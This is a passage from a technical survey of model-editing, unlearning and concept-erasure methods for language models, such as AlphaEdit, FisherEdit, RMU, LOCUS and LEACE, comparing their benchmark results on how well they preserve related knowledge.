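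Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100. Specificity was 74.2% with SUIT, 31.0% with AlphaEdit and 28.2% with MEMIT, and SUIT's efficacy was 99.7%. AlphaEdit's specificity is far below the 67.9% in its own paper because this test is stricter. It uses only questions that the original model answered correctly, and the edited model has to produce the same answer, not just prefer it to the inserted one. As with AlphaEdit, this protection can be taken too far, since removing too much of the key improved specificity further but weakened the edit.

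### FisherEdit protects important weights

FisherEdit drops the projection and protects individual weights instead of directions. It gives each weight an importance F, the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, which shows how sensitive the predictions are to a change in it. The method then minimises

|ΔK − (M − WK)|² + |ΔKₚ|² + λ Σ F·Δ²,

where the last sum runs over every weight in the matrix.

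Suppose two weights contribute equally to a correction of size 1, and their importances are 100 and 1. A uniform penalty would change each by 0.5, making the last sum 25.25. Weighting the penalty by importance puts 99% of the change on the less important weight and reduces the sum to 0.99. For small changes, half of this sum approximates the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, so FisherEdit is meant to limit the change in the model's behaviour directly. The approximation leaves out interactions between weights.

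Yang, Fu and colleagues estimated the importances from 1,000 exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, then made about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FisherEdit's specificity was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for FisherEdit with all importances set equal. The advantage over AlphaEdit nearly disappeared when they repeated the comparison with three random orders of the edits, with average specificity of 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's advantage in paraphrase success was more stable, at 92.7% against 90.2%.

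The two methods differed more clearly in general ability. FisherEdit's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, while AlphaEdit's rose more. AlphaEdit's scores also dropped noticeably on HumanEval, a coding test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while FisherEdit's stayed stable on both. The science comparison may favour FisherEdit a little because FisherEdit used exam questions to set its importances.

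None of these methods protects other facts about the edited subject well. On Olmo-3, FisherEdit's specificity was 73.3% on CounterFact, which tests facts about other subjects, but 42.3% on RippleEdits, which tests facts about the same subject. AlphaEdit scored 72.8% and 33.4%. SUIT did no better than AlphaEdit on same-subject facts in the RippleEdits comparison described earlier. This is probably because the key represents the subject. Questions about Chrome's developer and Chrome's release date produce nearly the same key at the end of the name, so no restriction on keys can separate them.

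### Keeping edits outside the original weights

Another way to protect a model's other knowledge is to leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores each edit as an entry in a table. If a question's hidden state is close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the stored output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. WISE keeps edits in a separate side memory, and a router selects either that memory or the original weights for each question.

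Wan and colleagues developed MeG, which generates weights for each question. For every edit, they first train one extra neuron that makes the model give the new answer. A diffusion model, like those that generate images, then learns to produce the neuron's weights from the text of the question. A small "familiarity" network determines whether to use the neuron. It is trained to sort the edited questions into ten random classes, so it tends to be confident about questions it has seen and uncertain about others. When it is uncertain, MeG sets the neuron's weights to zero and the original model answers.

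After MeG made 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3 in one batch, the model gave the new answer to 98.9% of the edited questions and its original answer to 85.0% of unrelated ones. With MEMIT, the figures were 75.7% and 10.5%. MeG's extra neuron added only about 6% to the time per answer in a test on a smaller model, Phi-2.

All three methods are weakest at recognising which questions an edit should affect. MeG's success on paraphrases fell from 81.4% with 1,024 edits to 61.3% with 10,000. On Phi-2, removing the familiarity network lowered the share of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same from 88.7% to 53.8%. GRACE is even more sensitive to wording. Putting "Please answer the question" in front of an edited question cut its success from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under lenient scoring. When a method fails to recognise a question, it returns the old answer. This looks like excellent specificity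 if the question is unrelated, but it is a failure if the question is a paraphrase or asks about an entailed fact.

### The collapses of 2024

Developers who correct facts as they go out of date will edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J with facts from CounterFact, one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, specificity declined steadily and the model gradually forgot earlier edits before it collapsed. With ROME, a single "disabling" edit could cause the collapse. MEMIT was more robust to such edits, and the model forgot almost three times fewer earlier edits with it.

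Other studies in 2024 found that edited models also lost general abilities. ROME's code computed keys inconsistently, which caused some of its problems. Yang, Sun and colleagues therefore used a corrected version in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, but models edited with it still became unusable after 1,000 edits.

The number of separate updates matters as well as the number of facts. When Park and colleagues inserted the same 1,000 facts into Llama-3 in batches of 100, MEMIT had an efficacy of 76.2%. In batches of ten, or one at a time, it scored zero on efficacy, paraphrases and specificity. A plausible explanation is that each update distorts the outputs that the next one starts from, so the next correction has to be larger and does more damage. The runaway growth in AlphaEdit's changes under a very weak size penalty fits this explanation.

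### How long does newer protection last?

The newer methods keep working over many more updates. With one fact per update, AlphaEdit still had 96.5% efficacy on Llama-3 after 1,000 edits, but its specificity on Park and colleagues' strict test was only 16.5%. SUIT's specificity was 71.9%, barely lower than with 100 facts per update. SUIT also preserved general ability better than AlphaEdit over 5,000 edits.

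Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. These are the efficacy scores on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

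The score compares only the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would get about 50%. All four models were near that level at 5,000 edits. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to explain if damage simply accumulates. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

The general benchmarks also point to a late decline for Llama-3 8B. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit's original tests of general ability had stopped at 3,000 edits.

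AlphaEdit also didn't transfer to every model. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, but on Gemma-2 2B its efficacy was only 45.3%, and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP, which rescales the output and breaks the assumption that a change to W carries through linearly. Efficacy was also poor on Phi-3 (48.9%), but there the unedited model already rated "Paris" and "Berlin" about equally likely as an answer, so the low score may reflect a problem with the test.

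### What remains when models write their own answers?

Many of the efficacy scores above come from comparing two probabilities or from teacher forcing, which *The Mirage of Model Editing* showed inflates measured success. To test editing on models' real errors, Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, and edited only facts the models had got wrong.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7b-chat when it writes its answers freely, first for edits made separately to the original model and then after 1,000 edits in sequence. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. "Kept" is the score on unrelated questions.

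| Method | Success, single edit | Kept, single edit | Success, 1,000 edits | Kept, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 84.8% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 92.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 99.9% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

A single edit did little harm to unrelated knowledge, although the questions used to measure this don't test close neighbours. After 1,000 edits, no method had both a useful success rate and good retention. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no batch-editing method reached 30% on Llama-3 at any batch size.

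These results cast the most doubt on the published trade-offs for GRACE and WISE, which had both looked nearly perfect on success and specificity together. GRACE does have perfect retention, but almost none of its edits succeed. WISE kept all of its answers to unrelated questions after 1,000 zsRE edits but only 18.4% after 1,000 QAEdit edits, so its router's performance evidently depends on how easily it can distinguish the edited questions from the rest.

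The efficacy figures for AlphaEdit and FisherEdit are similarly uncertain, because neither method's own paper measures efficacy on freely written answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't test either method. Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text even though their probability scores matched the published ones. Fixing a fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they couldn't determine whether another fault or the editing was responsible. FisherEdit's one-point lead over AlphaEdit in average score is therefore weak evidence of which method gives better answers in use.

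SUIT and MeG are less exposed to this problem because their developers scored answers that the models generated. Such scores can still overstate success if they cover only the beginning of a reply. For ROME on Llama-3, free generation alone lowered success from 98.5% to 96.7%, but letting the model continue past the length of the correct answer halved it, from 95.4% to 47.8%. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but continued with the claim that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

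## What does unlearning a subject cost in related subjects?

A knowledge edit usually changes one fact, but unlearning a subject is meant to remove everything a set of texts teaches about it, which puts much more related knowledge at risk. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same information about chemistry or cybersecurity can be both useful and harmful, so removing it may prevent legitimate uses. Keeping the harmless part is also risky, because a model may be able to rebuild the removed capability from it.

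### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

In a language model, gradient ascent acts on P(x), the probability that the model gives to a text x. Ordinary training lowers −log P(x), while gradient ascent lowers

L_GA = average of log P(x) over the forget set.

This loss has no minimum because log P(x) keeps falling as P(x) approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text.

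*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), a method from 2024, adds a brake. It compares P(x) with P₀(x), the probability that the original model gave to the same text:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (P(x)/P₀(x))^β) over the forget set.

This loss can't fall below zero. Each text pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but the strength of the push is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is P(x)/P₀(x). The multiplier starts at 1. If β is 0.1 and the model now gives every token of a 50-token text 40% of its original probability, r is about 10⁻²⁰ and the multiplier is about 0.02, so the text has almost stopped influencing the weights. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the comparison with the original model.

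*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on internal vectors instead of output probabilities. Let h(t) be the vector for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the original model's vector for it. RMU picks a random direction u and a length c, and minimises

L_RMU = average of |h(t) − c·u|² over forget tokens + α · average of |h(t) − h₀(t)|² over retain tokens.

The first term moves the vectors for all forget tokens towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps the vectors for retain tokens where they were, and α sets the strength of this second term.

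Gradient ascent and NPO have no retain term, so developers often add one. *Gradient difference*, for example, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In all these methods, the retain term directly affects only the texts in the retain set. A harmless biology text outside that set still passes through the changed weights, and its vectors may move along with those of the dangerous texts they resemble. Something similar probably happened in the Challenger experiment, where RMU affected every "Challenger" with a capital letter.

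### What the benchmarks count as kept

Whether a method seems to harm related subjects depends on what the benchmark counts as knowledge to keep. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, compare several widely used benchmarks, including these four:

| Benchmark | To forget | To keep |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of a group of invented authors | The other invented authors, real authors and world facts |
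| MUSE | Part of a collection of news or Harry Potter texts | The rest of the collection |
| WMDP | Dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | General exam questions, some on nearby subjects, and conversation |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 public figures | Neighbouring facts, general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency |

RWKU comes closest to directly testing knowledge related to the unlearned target. In TOFU and MUSE, the kept examples resemble the forgotten ones because both come from the same collection, but they were not selected for their relation to a particular target. WMDP relies mostly on broad tests, where an average score can hide a loss in one subject.

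### Inside and outside the retain set

TOFU's three kinds of kept question can show how far a retain set's protection reaches. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used several methods to remove a tenth of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B. The retain set held only the other invented authors, so the models did not train on real authors or world facts during unlearning. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, with a maximum of 1. Preference optimization here means training the model to reply "I don't know" to forget questions while also training it on the retain set.

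| Questions | Retrained reference | Gradient difference | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.976 | 0.466 | 0.773 |
| Real authors | 0.923 | 0.817 | 0.525 |
| World facts | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.856 |

Knowledge of world facts survived both preference optimization and gradient difference. Preference optimization did the most damage to knowledge of real authors, probably because the model learned to decline questions about authors and the retain set taught it to make exceptions only for invented ones. Gradient difference did the most damage to knowledge of the invented authors in the retain set, even though training on them was meant to protect that knowledge. These authors are also the closest to the ones being forgotten, since the model learned all the invented authors together from questions of the same kind.

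TOFU's overall utility score hides this loss. It combines the wording score with two probability-based measures across all three kinds of question. Gradient difference scored 0.589, close to the retrained reference's 0.614, although its score for answers about the other invented authors had halved. Plain gradient ascent scored zero, as did a variant with a term meant to keep predictions on the retain set unchanged.

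Training on a retain set can also fail to protect new texts from the same source. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used web pages on biology and computing as retain sets. Gradient difference struggled to prevent damage to general Wikipedia text, and often to unseen pages from the retain collection. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* similarly found that training on kept examples can fix errors on those examples but leave errors on others.

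### One hundred forget sets

Most studies vary the method and keep the forget set fixed, but Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the forget set in *PreUnlearn*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the unwanted tokens in the model's own predictions and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions.

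Damage to a passage is measured as its perplexity after unlearning divided by its original perplexity, so a ratio of 1 means no change. With gradient ascent on Llama, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about the other nine topics. Damage was smaller on less related passages, but it was still severe on subjects with no evident connection to the target. For every combination of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set and lowest on the other topics.

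Gradient ascent changed Qwen even more, with a ratio of 12.85 on the forget set, compared with only 1.05 to 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL. Su and colleagues connect the difference to gradient ascent having no retain term. But at a ratio of 1.05, the model still predicts the target text almost as well as before, so little damage elsewhere would not show that the method is selective.

Su and colleagues therefore also calculated a damage ratio, which relates the damage to the amount of forgetting:

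damage ratio = log(perplexity ratio on kept text) / log(perplexity ratio on forget set).

A value of 0 means the kept text was unaffected, and 1 means it was damaged as much as the target. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama give a ratio of log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 0.81 for the same topic and log 2.42 / log 5.20 = 0.54 for other topics.

Perplexity can rise without a loss of facts, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and gave them to the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent. The perplexity ratios in this comparison differ slightly from the averages above.

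| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The losses follow the same order as the perplexities but are much smaller than the perplexities suggest. Much of the rise in perplexity probably reflects a general decline in predicting text, which still lets the model recognise many facts among several options. Much of the target knowledge also remained. Other topics lost almost a third as many points as the forget set, so gradient ascent was poorly targeted by this measure too. The same topic lost only 0.7 points more than other topics, which is weak evidence that related facts suffered more. Su and colleagues ran the quiz for only one model and one method.

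### Predicting the damage from the texts

The damage also varied by topic. Unlearning some topics did more harm to others, and some topics were more vulnerable regardless of what was unlearned. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage ratio for each pair of forget set and kept set before unlearning. Their predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and similarity as measured by a separate small language model. They did not use gradients from the model to be unlearned.

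The strongest feature was the distance between the average vectors of the two sets. The greater the distance, the smaller the damage. For a tenth topic that the predictors had not seen in training, the best predictor explained the following shares of the variation in the damage ratio:

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 71% | 75% |
| NPO | 58% | 69% |
| UNDIAL | 87% | 89% |

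These figures somewhat overstate predictive power because each comes from the best of three predictors. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the other two explained only 50% and 26%.

Su and colleagues recommend using the predictors to rank pairs by risk, but it is less clear how well the predictors do this. For UNDIAL, they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, but a control experiment with the same procedure gives 0.59 for Llama. If the lower figure is right, the predictors may mostly distinguish same-topic pairs from the rest. That would explain much of the variation without ranking the many other pairs correctly.

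The prediction relied on training data from unlearning 90 forget sets with the same model and method, so this approach would be worthwhile only for a developer who expects many requests. Still, the results suggest that a developer can find some of the knowledge at risk by comparing texts, without first measuring the model's internal vectors.

### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

When a model unlearns dangerous knowledge, the most important related knowledge is often the harmless use of the same concept. In cybersecurity, for example, a user might ask how to break into a database or how to protect one. Kale and Harris argue that the standard benchmarks don't test this distinction because none of them pairs harmful and harmless uses of a concept.

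Kale and Harris's benchmark contains 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. Each pair matches a harmful answer with a benign question and answer on the same concept. The harmful answers came from an existing collection written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 wrote the benign half. Kale and Harris first trained four models on both halves, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. All four methods also trained the models on the benign half during unlearning.

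Another language model then scored the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to benign questions for helpfulness, from 0 to 1. For each concept c,

separation(c) = helpfulness(c) − harmfulness(c).

*Contextual separation* is the average over all concepts, weighted by each concept's number of questions. A model scores 0 if it gives useless answers to everything or if it is both fully helpful and fully harmful.

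Kale and Harris also trained two models for comparison. One saw only the benign half, which makes it the retrained reference. The other saw the benign half and a refusal for every harmful prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the separation scores for the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct in the last column:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation | Separation, Qwen |
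|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the pairs | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| After training on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

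Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but left Llama less helpful on benign questions than before it was trained on any of the pairs. RMU and SimNPO kept most of the helpfulness but removed less of the harm. RMU, the best unlearning method on Llama, reached half the reference model's separation. On Qwen, RMU was only slightly better than the model before any training on the pairs.

The benign questions are about material that the models trained on during unlearning, so the loss of helpfulness is another case of damage inside the retain set. Helpfulness may have fallen more for benign uses that the retain set doesn't cover.

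RMU worked better on larger models. Its separation score rose from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter version. But the score before any training on the pairs also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38, so part of the gain came from the larger model itself.

The model affected which concepts separated well more than the method did. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the top three for all four methods, and automation was always in the bottom three. But on the small Qwen model, automation was in the top three for three of the methods. A concept that separates cleanly in one model may therefore not do so in another.

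The comparison with refusal training needs some care because the refusal-trained model received extra examples of refusals, and the test questions closely resemble its training data. A refusal also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The two halves of each pair have different authors, so a model might partly distinguish them by writing style. Kale and Harris left out concepts they considered inherently malicious, such as bioterrorism, so the results apply mainly to fraud, disinformation and similar harms.

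### Removing shared directions first

Unlearning a text can damage other knowledge if the text shares most of its internal vector with harmless texts. One remedy is to remove the shared part before calculating the update. Sondej and Yang illustrate the problem with a small Llama model. The weight update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update that would unlearn Madrid as the capital of Spain, so the first update would also work against the fact about Madrid. Its similarity to the update for the same Paris sentence was only 0.54 in German and 0.16 in Russian. Unlearning the Paris fact in English would therefore do more to harm the fact about Madrid than to remove the Paris fact in German or Russian.

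Sondej and Yang's method, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR), removes directions common to many texts from the input vectors, much as SUIT does with the keys of edited subjects. It also removes common directions from the gradients that flow back through the network, then calculates the weight change from the resulting inputs and gradients. They removed 24 directions from the inputs and 36 from the gradients.

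In an invented example, the vector for the Paris sentence is (0.9, 0.44, 0) and the vector for the Madrid sentence is (0.9, 0, 0.44). The first entry represents what sentences about capitals have in common. The two vectors have an overlap of 0.81, close to the maximum of about 1 for vectors of this length. Setting the first entry to zero changes the Paris vector to (0, 0.44, 0), and an update in that direction doesn't affect Madrid. The update is also only about a fifth as effective on Paris, so the method has to take larger or more steps.

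Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, the best of the other methods had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, so they stopped those methods at a 3% rise instead. If the loss starts at 2, these limits correspond to perplexity rises of about 0.2% and 6%, much smaller than those from gradient ascent in *PreUnlearn*.

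Each model was then retrained on related facts to see how much of the knowledge came back. On biology, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large for CIR as for the best rival. The factor is so large because the rival had almost no drop left. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points, from 100% to the 25% expected from guessing, so the rival's remaining drop must have been less than one point.

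The Wikipedia limit is a weak measure of damage to related subjects, because a model could lose much of its harmless virology before its average loss on general text rose by 0.1%. There is some reason to expect CIR to protect such knowledge, since it finds the common directions in the forget texts themselves, and texts about dangerous biology share ordinary biology. Questions about ordinary biology would directly test whether CIR protects it.

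### Locating the capability

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) restrict which weights can change and in which directions. Their method, LOCUS, starts by pairing each dangerous question with a harmless one with the same topic and structure.

1. To find where the capability takes effect, it copies internal vectors from the harmless question into the run on the dangerous one, and then the other way round. A component matters if the first swap weakens the correct answer and the second strengthens it. LOCUS keeps the components with the largest effects and, by default, allows changes to 1% of their weights.
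2. It takes the differences between the vectors in each pair and finds their main directions. It removes whatever these directions share with those used by a sample of ordinary text, and suppresses the remainder in the weights.
3. It trains the model briefly to forget, after removing from each update the directions that would most affect the loss on ordinary text.

Because the two questions in a pair share a topic, their difference should represent the dangerous content rather than biology as a whole. Das and Roy tested the method on three models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when its average WMDP accuracy was reduced from 62.1% to around 40%, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

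| Method | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4% | 8.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 14.85 |
| Gradient difference | 60.2% | 11.20 |
| Method acting on internal vectors | 62.5% | 9.85 |
| LOCUS | 64.9% | 8.91 |

The separate benchmarks are a better guide than the paper's overall utility scores, because the paper reports 87.4% for gradient ascent when its own formula gives about 79%.

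The methods barely differed when they removed little, and LOCUS's advantage grew as they removed more. But removing more also reduced the model's overall utility. When LOCUS could change 1% of the selected weights, WMDP accuracy was 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its utility. At 5%, accuracy fell only to 38.8%, while retained utility dropped to 91.8%.

Das and Roy also checked whether unlearning one dangerous subject lowered accuracy on the others. Unlearning biology lowered Qwen's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry. This is a much more specific test than MMLU, and LOCUS passed it on all three models.

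The test may also have been fairly easy. The directions for different dangerous subjects overlapped by only 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They overlapped more with the directions for ordinary text, by 0.19 to 0.32, partly because there were more of those directions. When dangerous biology is removed, harmless biology is harder to preserve than cybersecurity. MMLU includes some biology, but a loss there might not show in the average score. Testing the unlearned model on the harmless half of each pair would be a more direct check.

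### Can an editor unlearn?

A developer can also make a model unlearn a fact by editing the model to answer "I don't know". *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared editing methods used this way with standard unlearning methods. One test removed 40 of 217 facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in its original training, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Another removed 20 of 400 facts about invented contracts that the researchers had just taught it. The scores again measure overlap with the correct answer, and the model should keep the remaining facts in each dataset.

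| Method | Real facts: removed | Real facts: kept | Contracts: removed | Contracts: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On real facts, both editors were better than gradient difference at removing the targeted facts and keeping the rest, although only gradient difference had a retain set to train on. On the contract facts, AlphaEdit destroyed three quarters of what it should have kept. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because models store newly taught facts differently from older ones. Another possible reason is that the contract facts are much more closely related to one another, since they all come from two types of contract. The real facts cover many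 unrelated subjects, so few of the facts to be kept are closely related to the removed ones, and the test on real facts can't show much about damage to related knowledge.

A low score on the removed facts doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". Li and colleagues got better refusals by having the model write a suitable one for each question before the edit.

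Li and colleagues also found a way to make ROME and MEMIT usable. Both methods broke the model when they edited the 40 questions separately. Because refusals, unlike ordinary edits, can all have the same answer, Li and colleagues joined questions in groups of five, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63 on a combined measure of removing and keeping knowledge, which has a maximum of 2. Gradient difference scored 1.60 and AlphaEdit 1.64.

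Hossain and Kagal's results on TOFU are less encouraging, and some of the questions that TOFU expects the model to still answer are closer to the forgotten material. TOFU measures forgetting by comparing how the unlearned model and the retrained reference rate correct answers against incorrect ones on each forget question. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test for a difference between the two sets of results gives a p-value above 0.05. None of the standard unlearning methods passed. In-context editing passed with a p-value of 0.249 when it supplied wrong answers in the prompt, but it doesn't change the weights, and its utility was 0.473 against the reference's 0.614. WISE kept its utility at about 0.61 but forgot almost nothing, partly because the version Hossain and Kagal used didn't apply the edits when the model wrote its own answers.

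ROME also met TOFU's standard for forgetting some authors, with a p-value of 0.121, when it replaced every answer with the word "dummy", but it damaged almost everything the model could say about authors. On the invented authors that the model should have kept, its score fell from the reference's 0.976 to 0.089, and on real authors, from 0.923 to 0.126. Its score on world facts fell less, from 0.897 to 0.626.

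## Can a concept be erased from a model's internal vectors without harming correlated ones?

Editing and most unlearning methods change a model's weights. Erasing a concept from internal vectors leaves the weights alone and applies a fixed formula to each vector to remove the concept. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, and its vectors also encode gender. A developer may want to remove gender so that the classifier can't rely on it. But some professions have far more women than men, so removing gender may also remove information about profession.

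### Linear guardedness

Most erasure methods aim for *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the vectors better than by making the same guess for every vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. For gender, the women's biographies must have the same average vector as the men's. Equivalently, every entry of the vector must have zero covariance with the concept, meaning no linear relation to it.

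If every group has the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the group with lower expected loss than a constant guess, provided the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so its average score is the same for every group. Under a convex loss, spreading the scores around that shared average can't lower the expected loss.

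Nonlinear classifiers may still detect the concept. Suppose one entry of the vector is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but checking whether the entry is 0 reveals everyone's gender.

### Why iterative projection removes too much

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, removes a concept in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
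2. Remove from every vector its component along the classifier's weight vector, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats a constant guess.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested INLP on word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

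Removing one direction would be enough to erase a concept with two values, because the two average vectors differ along a single line. A trained classifier's weights usually point in a somewhat different direction, so removing that direction leaves part of the difference, which the next classifier can still use. Each round also removes a dimension that may hold other information. For biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

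The loss was larger when the task and the concept were more closely correlated. In another test, INLP removed information about whether a tweet's writer used African American or Standard American English from a classifier that predicted whether the tweet was happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop was intended, since the classifier had been using dialect as a clue. But 67% is well below the 76% it reached when dialect didn't predict sentiment, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment too.

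In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a single projection to remove only the difference between the average vectors for the two genders. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, though INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

### LEACE step by step

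LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also removes the difference in one step, but first accounts for how the vectors vary. Let μ be the average vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the entries, and s the list of each entry's covariance with a two-valued concept.

1. *Centre* the vector by subtracting μ.
2. *Whiten* it by multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). The entries are now uncorrelated, and every direction has the same variance.
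3. *Project* out the direction that covaries with the concept, which is now Σ^(−1/2)s.
4. *Undo the whitening* by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

Together, the steps give

r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

The first bracket is proportional to the best linear prediction of the concept from x, so LEACE makes a larger correction to vectors that show the concept more clearly. The covariance of the new vectors with the concept is s − s = 0, as guardedness requires.

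In an invented example, the vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, and s is (0.4, 0.2). Whitening halves the first entry, so s becomes (0.2, 0.2) and a centred vector (2, 0) becomes (1, 0). Projecting out the whitened s leaves (0.5, −0.5), and undoing the whitening gives LEACE's result, (1, −0.5). Projecting out s without whitening gives (0.4, −0.8). Both projections achieve linear guardedness, but the average squared change over all the data is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 without whitening.

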